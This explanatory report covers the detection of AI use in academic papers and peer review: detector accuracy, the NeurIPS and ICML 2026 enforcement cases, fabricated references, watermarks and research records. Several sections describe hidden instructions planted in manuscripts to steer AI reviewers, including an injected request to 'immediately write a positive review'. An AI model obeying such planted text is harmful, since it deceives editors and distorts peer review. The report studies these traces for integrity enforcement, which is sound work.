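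| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a person, with no AI | 0% | 1.0% |
| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By AI, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By AI, from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The 0% false alarm rate may be slightly too low, since these old reviews are public and the detectors' developers may have trained on them. But Pangram reports about one false alarm in 10,000 for human text, and eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* discusses a claim of one in 24,000 for a newer version. Both figures are consistent with the 0% result.

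The 3.1% false positive rate for AI-polished reviews matters more in practice, because many conferences let reviewers polish their text with AI. Saha and colleagues checked these cases by hand and confirmed that the AI had added no technical content. The rate varied with the polishing model, from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.5% for a Qwen model, so a reviewer's risk of being falsely accused depends partly on which model she uses. Machine translation caused similar errors, but small Grammarly-style corrections did not.

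When the prompt didn't tell the model to preserve the content, or when it included the paper under review, the model sometimes went beyond polishing and added points the reviewer hadn't intended. Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews "AI". A reviewer in that case has broken the rule without knowing it, so neither "false positive" nor "caught" is a very good description.

Authors can also try to evade detection with "humanisers", programs that rewrite AI text to look human. After one humaniser rewrote fully AI-generated reviews, Pangram labelled 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed". GPTZero still caught 86.7%, but it also labelled 65.6% of the humanised versions of polished human reviews as AI. Running an honest, polished review through a humaniser may therefore make it more likely to be flagged. The three open-source detectors caught none of the humanised AI reviews.

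Under a complete ban on AI, Pangram's "Mixed" results would count as violations, which would catch more of the people who try to evade detection. The ban would still miss most polishing, since Pangram labelled about three quarters of the polished reviews "Human".

Second-language writers are still at a disadvantage, though for a different reason than in 2023. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025, 72% of papers from countries without an English-speaking majority showed signs of AI help, compared with 37% from countries with one. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of AI-polished texts regardless of who wrote them, it will wrongly flag second-language writers more often because they use AI for polishing more often.

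### Skilled readers

People who read a lot of AI prose can learn to recognise it. Pangram advertises its product as the only detector that outperformed human experts in a study, which implies that the experts beat the other detectors. The company has an interest in the comparison. Pangram also says that AI prose is less sophisticated than people expect, and tends towards clichés and metaphors that make little sense.

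In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Kevin Munger (2026), a journal editor, reports that within two months he received three papers to review that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Asked how he knows, he answers, "I can tell." By his account, each journal required authors to disclose AI use, and each disclosure was missing or incomplete. He wrote to the editors, who told him they would not act but that he could mention his concerns in his review.

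A reader who judges a text to be AI-written may well be right, but nobody has measured how often such readers are wrong, so an editor can't weigh that judgement as she could a tested detector's. A reader does have the advantage of being able to point to a meaningless metaphor or a paragraph that contradicts the results, which the author can then answer. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia note that an author has nothing to rebut when a detector gives only a score, such as 0.87.

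### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the papers it flags if few papers are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 papers are AI-written, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 others, so 90 of its 189 flags, or 48%, are right. If 3,000 are AI-written, it makes 2,700 correct flags and 70 wrong ones.

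| Share of papers that are AI-written | Flags that are right, at a 1% false positive rate | Flags that are right, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 30% | 97% | 99.7% |

The same score from the same detector can therefore mean even odds of a violation at one journal and be strong evidence of one at another. Before acting on a flag, an editor needs to estimate how common violations are among her own submissions. Methods that measure AI use across whole literatures don't provide that estimate, because they count permitted editing as well as violations.

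She also needs the right false positive rate. Pangram's published rate of one in 10,000 applies to human text that AI hasn't touched, while Saha and colleagues measured 3.1% for polished reviews. Suppose a conference that allows polishing receives 10,000 reviews, and that AI wrote 100 of them, polished 6,000 and had no part in 3,900. The detector would catch about 97 of the AI-written reviews but wrongly flag about 186 of the polished ones, so only about a third of its flags would be right. If she applied the published rate to every review that AI didn't write, she would expect about one false accusation and 99% of flags to be right.

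### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to substantially write their papers themselves and use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors could still use AI in the research behind the paper. They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Violations could lead to rejection without review.

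NeurIPS (2026) reported in a June blog post that the chairs had run Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the submissions. Of 969 papers, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, meaning that Pangram had flagged every window of text.

To check whether the detector tended to wrongly flag this kind of writing, the chairs ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing that publishes similar work. Those papers came out before ChatGPT, and none scored as high as 50%. That is good evidence, though with only 159 papers the true false positive rate could still be nearly 2%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 18 of 969 papers if every author had obeyed the rule, which is too few to explain the 273 perfect scores.

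The 2022 papers can't show how Pangram scores text that authors polished with a chatbot, which the rule allowed, but ICLR 2026 provides better evidence. The chairs mention that Pangram classed only 1% of the papers accepted there as AI-generated. In most ICLR submissions with a disclosure statement, authors said they had used AI to edit the text, so if polishing alone often produced high scores, far more than 1% of accepted papers should have received them.

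The chairs were also concerned that a 300-word window might contain only a little AI text, so they reran the test with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of that drop came from missed AI text. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and all ten scored at least 90% with the default windows, but only seven did with the shorter windows and none did with 50-word windows.

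The chairs also took 100-word passages from ten of the FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter them in a dozen ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permissible edits. It never flagged a passage when the AI had completed 20% or less of it.

The chairs settled on these thresholds:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
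|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | The author had submitted several solo papers, or an author had another paper rejected this way | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors showed that they had complied |

The first three groups make up the 178 rejections (18.4% of submissions), which authors could not appeal "under standard circumstances". The 123 papers in the last group are 12.7% of submissions. The share scoring at least 90% is also 12.7%, but those are different papers.

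For those 123 papers, authors had until June 15 to send a version history showing the paper before any use of AI, just after the heaviest AI edits, and in its final form. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence.

Critics rightly objected that the tests were too small. If Pangram wrongly flagged one polished passage in ten, it would still have a 35% chance of flagging none of the ten tested. The chairs acknowledged the small sample and pointed to their cautious thresholds and the other evidence they had used. They could also have published the FAccT results for 100-word windows, because the published control scores use the default windows, unlike the decisions.

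Saha and colleagues consider their findings compatible with the rejections. Their 3% error rate applies to roughly one window, and if errors are independent, a polished paper is very unlikely to have most of its windows wrongly flagged. But the errors may not be independent, since an author whose natural style resembles AI prose could trigger the detector on every page. This also affects the second row of the table. A detector that wrongly flags someone's style will wrongly flag all of that person's papers, so a second high score adds less evidence than it seems to.

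Another objection is that Pangram is proprietary. A rejected author can't inspect how it reached its score, and the company regularly replaces the version that outsiders have tested. The chairs answered by running their own analyses and citing outside audits. That is a reasonable reply about accuracy in general, but it doesn't explain why the software flagged a particular paper.

The objection about the burden of proof is the hardest to answer. The chairs argued that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly look just like those who don't, and that such authors should keep records because the research community should not bear the burden of telling them apart. But the policy, as the chairs reproduced it, called for a statement and an attestation and did not mention a version history. Someone who wrote in a single file on her own laptop may have had nothing to send. The required format also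 suited only authors who had used AI, since a person who hadn't would have had no "before" and "after".

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a detector's report should never be enough on its own for a sanction. By that standard the chairs had their procedure backwards, because they rejected the 77 highest-scoring papers on the score alone but let authors with slightly lower scores defend themselves. The chairs could reply that higher scores leave less doubt, and most of the 178 papers probably did break the rule. Still, letting everyone submit evidence would have taken little work compared with reviewing 178 papers, and it would have caught some of the mistakes.

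NeurIPS does not appear to have published the outcome of the appeals. The histories of 123 borderline papers would have been the best available check on how often the detector was wrong in practice.

Some people doubt that the rule targets the right thing. Jessica, in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, separates authors who let AI do the thinking from those who have their own ideas and get AI to write them up. Suppose 40% of authors let AI do the thinking, 20% use it only to write up their own ideas, and 40% write for themselves. A near-perfect detector flags both groups of AI users and hardly anyone else, so two thirds of flagged authors let AI do the thinking. If wrongly rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as letting a bad one through, rejecting papers on the flag alone does as much harm as good. With slightly more authors who use AI only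 to write up their ideas, it does more harm than good.

The percentages are guesses, as Jessica says. The NeurIPS rule also banned AI drafting regardless of who had the ideas, so both groups broke it. The model is useful for deciding whether to adopt such a rule, because a conference that cares about ideas will reject some good papers under it even if its detector always identifies AI-written text correctly. Jessica still thinks the flood of questionable AI-generated papers is currently the bigger threat.

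### What a perfect text detector would miss

A detector that identified the origin of every word would still miss ideas, code and analysis produced by AI, because the prose doesn't show where they came from. The NeurIPS rule would have allowed an author to have an AI agent choose the hypothesis, write the code and run the analysis, as long as she wrote the paper herself.

The detector would also miss a reviewer who breaks the confidentiality rule by pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot, reads the answer and then writes the review himself, because the review contains no AI wording. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose that venues check whether someone's way of working followed the rule for that task, using disclosures and tool logs as well as the text. Their proposal doesn't yet cover code, data or research by teams of AI agents.

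As more people use AI, an editor learns less from finding it in a text. If nearly nine in ten biomedical papers contain some AI-assisted wording, a perfect detector would flag all of those papers, and the editor would know little more about any of them.

One alternative is to question the authors. The editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asked authors basic questions about their own submissions, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Some could not answer any of them, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. An author's inability to explain her own notation is a problem whether or not AI wrote the text. But the questions test understanding, and someone who has carefully studied an analysis run by AI could answer them all without having done any of the work.

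## Invented references, leftover chatbot phrases and hidden instructions

A detector's score gives an author nothing specific to answer. Other traces of AI use are stronger evidence because anyone can check each one. If a paper cites an article that seems not to exist, a reader can search for it, and the author can settle the question by producing it. Authors leave such traces by accident, but conference organisers have also begun to create them deliberately, by hiding instructions in manuscripts where a chatbot will read them but a person won't see them.

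### Leftover chatbot phrases

The simplest trace is part of the chatbot's reply that the author copied along with the text they wanted. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the editorial advisory council of the preprint server arXiv, gave two examples that 404 Media quoted. One is an offer to revise a 200-word summary. The other is a note that the data in a table are illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers from their experiments.

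A leftover chatbot note telling the author to replace the numbers is far more serious than a leftover offer of help. The author may have done all the research himself and simply missed the offer, but a paper that still contains the note may report numbers that nobody measured. He may also have replaced the numbers and forgotten to delete the note. The raw data would show which happened.

Retraction Watch and Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville keep public collections of published papers that contain leftover chatbot phrases. The collections show that these phrases can get past authors, reviewers and editors, but not how many papers AI helped to write, because an author who reads the paper through once will delete the phrases. As with tortured phrases, someone also has to check that a paper isn't just quoting the words.

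### References to works that do not exist

Language models can produce plausible references to works that do not exist. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* reporting an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for such references. About one paper in 2,828 cited at least one nonexistent work in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and in early 2026 (the audit covered the first seven weeks) it reached one in 277.

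The audited papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. PubMed, the related index, gives every article a number, which many reference lists include. According to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, software retrieved the record filed under each reference's number and compared it with the details in the reference list. A mismatch could mean that the cited work was invented, or that someone had shortened the title or attached the wrong number.

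Filters, some of them using AI, removed mismatches with harmless explanations. The software then searched for the remaining titles in four large databases: PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex. If a title turned up in any of them, the cited work existed, so the audit counted the mismatch as an ordinary reference error. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the title was missing from all four, which was the case for 4,046 references in 2,810 papers.

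The researchers estimated that 91% of the references their system flagged as fabricated really were. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be false alarms, or 1.5 for every 10,000 papers. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the period, they would make up more than a third of the flagged references in 2023, when there were about four per 10,000 papers, but under 3% in early 2026, when there were 57. So false alarms can't explain the increase, and correcting for them would make it steeper.

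The audit probably missed far more fabricated references than it wrongly counted. It estimated how often its flags were right but not how many fakes it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. It also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, according to HealthDay. Many invented references should be in that 23%, because an article that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, as a commenter on Retraction Watch's report pointed out. The commenter also suggested that publishers' software often gave the other fakes their numbers by attaching the nearest match.

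A second audit supports the suspicion of a large undercount. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. They searched for each title whether or not the reference had a number. Some real references fail such a search because the title is garbled or no database lists the work, so the researchers measured the failure rate before chatbots and counted only the excess over it. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply.

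This method gives an estimate of 8,140 invented references added to PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. Across all four sources, the estimate for 2025 is 146,932. These estimates rest on the assumption that only AI raised the failure rate after 2022, although more frequent citation of obscure or very new material could also have raised it. But subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more missing references, which fits the AI explanation. The figure of one paper in 277 is probably a minimum.

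In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers contained only one or two invented references. Topaz thinks many of these are honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool gave them. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Each fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. The audit also found 11 papers in one surgical journal that look like the work of a paper mill. They share two core authors and contain 15 invented references in total, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

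Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited missing works had usually published much less than others in their field (62% less on arXiv), and that the problem was less common in larger teams. Inexperienced authors are less likely to notice that a famous researcher never wrote the cited paper, and a larger team has more people who might check the references.

Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv that had unmatched references into journals, and estimated that 85% of the invented references remained after publication. Reviewers were evidently not looking references up before chatbots existed either, since earlier reviews found errors in about one in four references in medical journals.

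### What happens to papers with invented references

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Some of those papers were only weeks old, but many had been out for a year or more.

Editors disagree about what action to take. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argued in a commentary published alongside the audit that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at NIH, told Retraction Watch that the right action depends on how much the reference supports the paper's results, and Topaz takes a similar view. Resnik and Topaz have the better argument for published papers. One invented citation in an introduction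 is a poor reason to discard a sound clinical trial, but it may be reason enough to retract a review article, where the cited studies are the data. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers.

Conferences are much stricter, partly because they can act before publication. ICLR declared invented references a breach of its code of ethics and rejected every 2026 submission in which it confirmed one. According to ICLR (2026), software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in databases and on the web. It produced many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then rechecked them by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper,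 and authors could appeal.

ICLR rejected 779 submissions for breaking rules of all kinds, but has not said how many had invented references. It also ran AI-text detectors on the submissions, but only to tell area chairs where to look. It said it would act only if a person found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, had a larger problem with papers it had already accepted. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three of the field's conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. In 2026 the organisers of the ACL conference checked the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. After human experts confirmed each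 case, ACL rejected all of these papers, and their authors had to resubmit from the beginning. The organisers did not try to establish whether AI was involved, because their rule applies whether a person or AI made up the reference.

arXiv penalises the authors as well as the paper. In May 2026 Dietterich announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. Invented references and leftover chatbot phrases both qualify. He made the announcement in a thread on X rather than on arXiv's own site, as Tay points out. After the ban, an author must get new work accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which arXiv imposes that condition in some cases and typically lifts it after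 three papers.

Dietterich justifies the ban by saying that, after such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That goes further than the evidence, because a single invented reference proves only that nobody checked that reference, and the author may have been careful with the experiment. But invented references are a useful warning sign. Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, even though moderators don't systematically check reference lists. A preprint server can't audit experiments, so it is reasonable to base a rule on something it can check.

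Enforcement is harder. Zhao and colleagues estimated that before the ban, 79% of the invented references sent to arXiv got through moderation. Integrity specialists welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. It now limits each researcher to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, as Gault (2026) reported. Its volunteer moderators therefore have fewer papers to check, whether or not those papers involve AI.

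### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML, another of the largest AI conferences, set a trap for its peer reviewers in 2026. It had two policies on language models. Policy A prohibited them, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or suggest points to make. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, so everyone under it had agreed not to use a model.

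Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how the organisers checked. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. Someone reading the paper would not see the instruction. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

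*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method and explains why the phrases must be random. If an organiser used the same rare phrase for every paper, and one reviewer happened to use it habitually, the organiser would wrongly accuse that reviewer every time. Drawing the phrase at random for each paper prevents anyone's writing habits from matching it systematically.

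The number of possible phrases also matters because a conference tests so many reviews. One version that Rao and colleagues tested told the model to begin its review with one of 1,200 possible five-word openings. With a one in 1,200 chance of an accidental match, testing 10,000 honest reviews could lead to about eight false accusations.

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that the organisers drew any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. The risk to a real reviewer is higher, because a review may happen to contain several of the phrases. A review with ten of them contains 45 pairs, and the chance that one of those is the pair hidden in the paper under review is about one in 320 million. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews. Even if every review contained ten of the phrases, the chance of any false match would be about one in 4,000.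 Agarwal and colleagues calculated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A as 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Those figures account only for coincidental matches. A reviewer might also have noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it in the review, so a person read every flagged review to rule that out. The trap also avoids the problem detectors have with polished text. A spelling checker run only on the finished review can't pick up the phrases, because the hidden instruction is in the PDF.

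The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews, and deleted those reviews. Fifty-one people had more than half of their reviews flagged, and the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews. ICML requires authors to supply a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return for having the submission considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions. Some of the reviewers later wrote to the organisers to admit the violation.

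Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap may catch only "the most egregious and careless" use. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. A reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the chatbot's answer, and the models did not always follow the instruction, although most did so more than 80% of the time in tests. The 1% is therefore not an estimate of how many reviewers broke the rule. It also understates how often the trap worked, because the organisers divided by all reviews, including those under Policy B, where they took no action.

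### Should co-authors lose their papers?

ICML's penalty affected many people who had done nothing wrong. If one of five co-authors pasted a chatbot's answer into a review of someone else's work, ICML rejected their own paper, whatever its merits. The other four could not have prevented this because reviews are confidential, even from a reviewer's co-authors.

ICML had warned reviewers in its *Peer-review Ethics* that if they broke the AI policy, it could reject every submission on which they were an author. The organisers rejected only the papers for which the person was the designated reviewer. That penalty also makes sense because the authors owed the conference a review in return for having their paper considered, and their designated reviewer did not properly provide one. Simply removing these people from the reviewer pool would have relieved them of work.

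Even so, a penalty aimed at the individual would have been fairer. ICML could have barred the 506 reviewers from submitting to the next conference, which would have deterred them without making this year's co-authors lose their papers. It would also have treated offenders alike, whereas under the actual penalty the other 108 reviewers lost no paper because they were not reciprocal reviewers for active submissions.

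arXiv also typically holds all co-authors responsible, but it has a better case, because every author of a paper can check its references before agreeing to submit it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv makes an exception for people whose names someone added without their knowledge. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main sanction to the collaboration.

### Instructions hidden by authors

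Authors have also hidden instructions in their papers meant to make an AI reviewer praise the work. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted a paper containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review" and said the paper had breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* also reported on such prompts in published papers.

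An author caught hiding instructions in a paper could say he was only trying to expose reviewers who use AI, as ICML did. The wording of the instruction usually shows whether that is true. ICML's instruction asked for two arbitrary phrases and didn't try to influence the verdict. An instruction to write a positive review helps the author if it works, and it doesn't expose anyone because an editor can't distinguish the result from an ordinary favourable review.

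ICML forbids authors to hide such instructions and may reject all of an author's submissions for doing so, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". The objection about innocent co-authors applies here too, but less strongly, because the manuscript is their own. White text on a white page is hard to see, but they can search the file for it before submission.

### Watermarks added by the model's developer

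A company that runs a language model can also mark everything the model writes, without hiding anything in the input. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into green and red halves, and the split depends on the preceding word. The model then slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the mark by counting the green words.

In 200 words written by a person, about 100 will be green by chance. A watermarked passage of the same length might have 140, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million such passages. The test relies on the key rather than on style, so a person who writes like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged.

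Rewriting weakens the mark because whether a word is green depends on the word before it. If an editor or a second model changes enough words to break half of those pairs, the expected number of green words falls from 140 to 120. Human prose reaches 120 about once in 350 passages, so a conference that flagged every review at that level would falsely accuse more than 200 people in 80,000. A weak preference for green words is easier to detect in a longer text, but a thorough rewrite removes nearly all of that preference.

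A planted phrase survives rewriting better than a developer's watermark. Rao and colleagues had models insert an invented citation, made up of a random surname and year, into their reviews. After another model paraphrased the reviews, more than 94% of the marked reviews still contained the citation, probably because paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps names and dates. The watermark works even if the user never uploads a file, but it covers only that developer's models, and an author can use a different developer's model.

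### What each trace proves

| Trace | Did someone use AI? | Was someone careless? | Did someone intend to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover chatbot phrase | Yes, for that passage | Yes; nobody read the passage properly | Not shown |
| Reference to a non-existent work | Probably; people can invent references too | Yes, unless the invention was deliberate | Not shown by one or two; more likely with many |
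| ICML's two phrases in a review | Yes, almost certainly | Yes; the reviewer missed two odd phrases | Not shown, but the reviewer broke a rule he had accepted |
| Hidden request for a good review | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, by whoever inserted it |
| Strong developer's watermark | Yes, for that text | Not shown | Not shown |

The hidden request is the clearest evidence of intent, but it does not prove that AI wrote any of the paper. It also doesn't show which author inserted it, and an investigator would need the file's editing history to find out. For the ICML reviews, Agarwal and colleagues declined to judge the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. That was sensible, because the phrases prove that the reviewer used a model at some point but don't show how much of the review's judgement came from it.

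Of these traces, only a leftover note that the data are placeholders bears directly on whether a result is sound. An invented reference matters to the result when the argument depends on the nonexistent work.

These traces are easy to remove, so a paper without them may still be largely AI-written. Publishers are starting to check references automatically, and an author can run the same check before submitting. Once authors do this routinely, a clean reference list will not be evidence that a paper was written without AI. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Searching for a title can confirm that the cited paper exists, but somebody has to read the paper to check that it supports the claim.

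## Research records as proof of how work was done

A finished paper, even one with a clean reference list, contains little evidence of how its authors did the work. Investigators look for that evidence in records such as notebooks, instrument files, invoices and emails. Work with AI also leaves records, including chat logs and the logs of the computers that ran the code. These can be better evidence than anything in the text if someone kept them and the person under suspicion could not alter them.

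### Securing the evidence

A university secures the accused researcher's records at the start of an inquiry, if possible before the researcher learns of the complaint. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) has called this timing critical. A researcher who learns of the complaint first has time to delete files or fabricate missing records.

ORI's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) lists records a university may need to take, including notebooks, graphing files, the original files from instruments, forensic copies of hard drives, and orders from central facilities that run experiments for other laboratories. A forensic copy reproduces the whole drive, including whatever remains of deleted files. ORI also wants data files with their metadata because a screenshot leaves out these details, which a program or instrument stores alongside the data.

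Older ORI advice for paper notebooks is to count the pages, give each a unique identifier, and ask the researcher to countersign a receipt, so that the university can later show that nobody added or removed a page. The university must keep the evidence for seven years after the case ends. HHS estimated that securing the evidence and opening an inquiry would take an institution 160 hours on average, or about $17,700 of staff time.

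HHS's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2020), a request for advice on digital evidence, listed common mistakes universities make when collecting it: telling the researcher first, overlooking personal computers, not making forensic copies, and not documenting who held each item. In its reply, COGR (2020), an association of US research universities, pointed out that digital data is easy to copy, alter, delete and spread over many devices, so a university can hardly be sure it has everything.

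### Comparing the records with the paper

ORI wants a reviewer to be able to trace a published figure back to its source data without the author's help. Suppose a paper reports tumour sizes in 60 mice over eight weeks. The investigator starts with the published graph and works back through the graphing file, the spreadsheet and the scanner's files, checking at each step that the animals and values match. If the scanner recorded a tumour of 5 mm and the spreadsheet has 3 mm, somebody or something changed the number in between.

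She then turns to records that the laboratory did not make. If the supplier's invoices cover only 24 mice, the laboratory may have bred the rest, which the animal facility's cage records should show. If the facility never housed more than 24 in total, the paper's account is false. Door-access logs can show whether anyone entered the scanner room on the days listed in the notebook.

Timestamps help establish the order of events. For example, a final analysis saved before the last measurement needs explaining. A single date is weak evidence because a user can change a computer's clock. Investigators therefore compare dates from different places, as Harvard's expert did with the disputed Excel file in Gino's case. Emails are useful because the recipient and the mail server also have copies.

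Investigating allegations about AI also requires research records. When ORI announced its August 2026 guidance, it told institutions that they need more than AI detectors to prove misconduct. According to the University of Arizona's summary, the guidance lists purchasing records, access logs and intermediate files from figure preparation as evidence that an experiment took place.

### When records are missing or withheld

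Section 93.105 of the US rule gives the institution or HHS the burden of proving misconduct, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Missing records can help prove it, but HHS has twice narrowed the circumstances in which they can.

| Version | When missing records count against the researcher |
|---|---|
| 2004 proposal | Missing or inadequate records create a presumption of misconduct, which the researcher must rebut |
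| 2005 rule | They are evidence of misconduct if the researcher intentionally, knowingly or recklessly destroyed them, failed to keep them despite having the opportunity, or failed to produce them in time, and if this departed significantly from accepted practice |
| 2024 rule | They are evidence of misconduct if the researcher intentionally or knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegations, or claims to have them but refuses to provide them |

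HHS dropped the presumption in 2005 because commenters objected that researchers might not control the records, or might have had no duty to keep them at the time. The replacement, which FindLaw's *Evidentiary standards* reproduces in full, still covered a researcher who had recklessly kept no records, but the current wording does not. The 2005 wording still applies to allegations that an institution received before 2026, unless the institution and the researcher both choose the new one in writing.

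The rule no longer specifies that the mere absence of records is evidence of misconduct. Its current wording would not cover Schön's deletion of his raw data if he deleted it before he knew of the allegations. A committee may still count missing records against someone, because HHS wrote in 2024 that the two situations listed in the rule are not the only ones that can justify an adverse inference. But the committee has to argue from the facts of the case. Even in the listed situations, missing records are evidence for the committee to weigh and do not amount to a finding on their own.

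The narrower rule protects honest researchers who keep poor records. It also favours a fabricator who routinely deletes everything over one who deletes records only after being notified of an allegation. Universities can remove much of that advantage by requiring researchers to keep their data for a fixed period and treating a breach as an offence under their own standards.

Missing records can hurt an innocent researcher too. Anyone who claims honest error has to prove it, and according to Arizona's summary, this applies when an AI tool has altered research data. If a researcher asks a chatbot to tidy a spreadsheet and it also changes some of the values, the chat log may be her only proof that she didn't ask for those changes.

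It is unclear whether a chat log is a "research record". The regulation defines one as a record of data or results, and its open-ended list of examples does not mention AI. A chat in which a model analysed the measurements probably qualifies, but one about punctuation probably doesn't. The university can secure both kinds of chat because its duty extends to "other evidence", but the provision on refusing to hand over records covers only research records.

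### Chat logs in practice

In its review of Dartmouth's provost, Santiago Schnell, the college's committee relied on chat logs from his college-provided account with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and did not use an AI detector. The committee found that after peer reviewers asked for major revisions to a chemistry paper he wrote alone, he used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix errors in code and generate figures. In one prompt, he gave Claude the paper's files and told it to "make the corrections". The journal's publisher required authors to disclose such use, but the paper contained no disclosure.

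Schnell told the college's president that he had relied on older instructions to authors and that his AI use did not require disclosure, although disclosing it "would have been the best approach". He later wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code review and consistency checks. He did not mention Claude, an omission that a detector could not have exposed. *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) reported that Schnell resigned on October 28, 2026, the day after the date on the committee's report.

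The logs covered only part of his AI use. In one prompt he mentioned a draft that he had asked ChatGPT to write. The committee requested logs from the personal accounts he had used for his writing, but he did not provide them. He had at least 30 publications, and the committee reviewed only work for which it had records of his AI use. If he had used only a personal account, the committee might have had no logs to review, so a college that relies on its own logs will mostly catch people who use the tools it provides.

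### What to keep

Chat logs are one of several records that AI-assisted work can leave.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the researcher asked for and received | Whether he also used another account |
| Model name and version | Which system to use when repeating the work | Whether the developer still offers that version |
| Code commits (saved versions of a program) | How the code changed, and in what order | Whether anyone ran it |
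| Run logs | Which program ran, when, with what settings and results | Whether other runs took place elsewhere |
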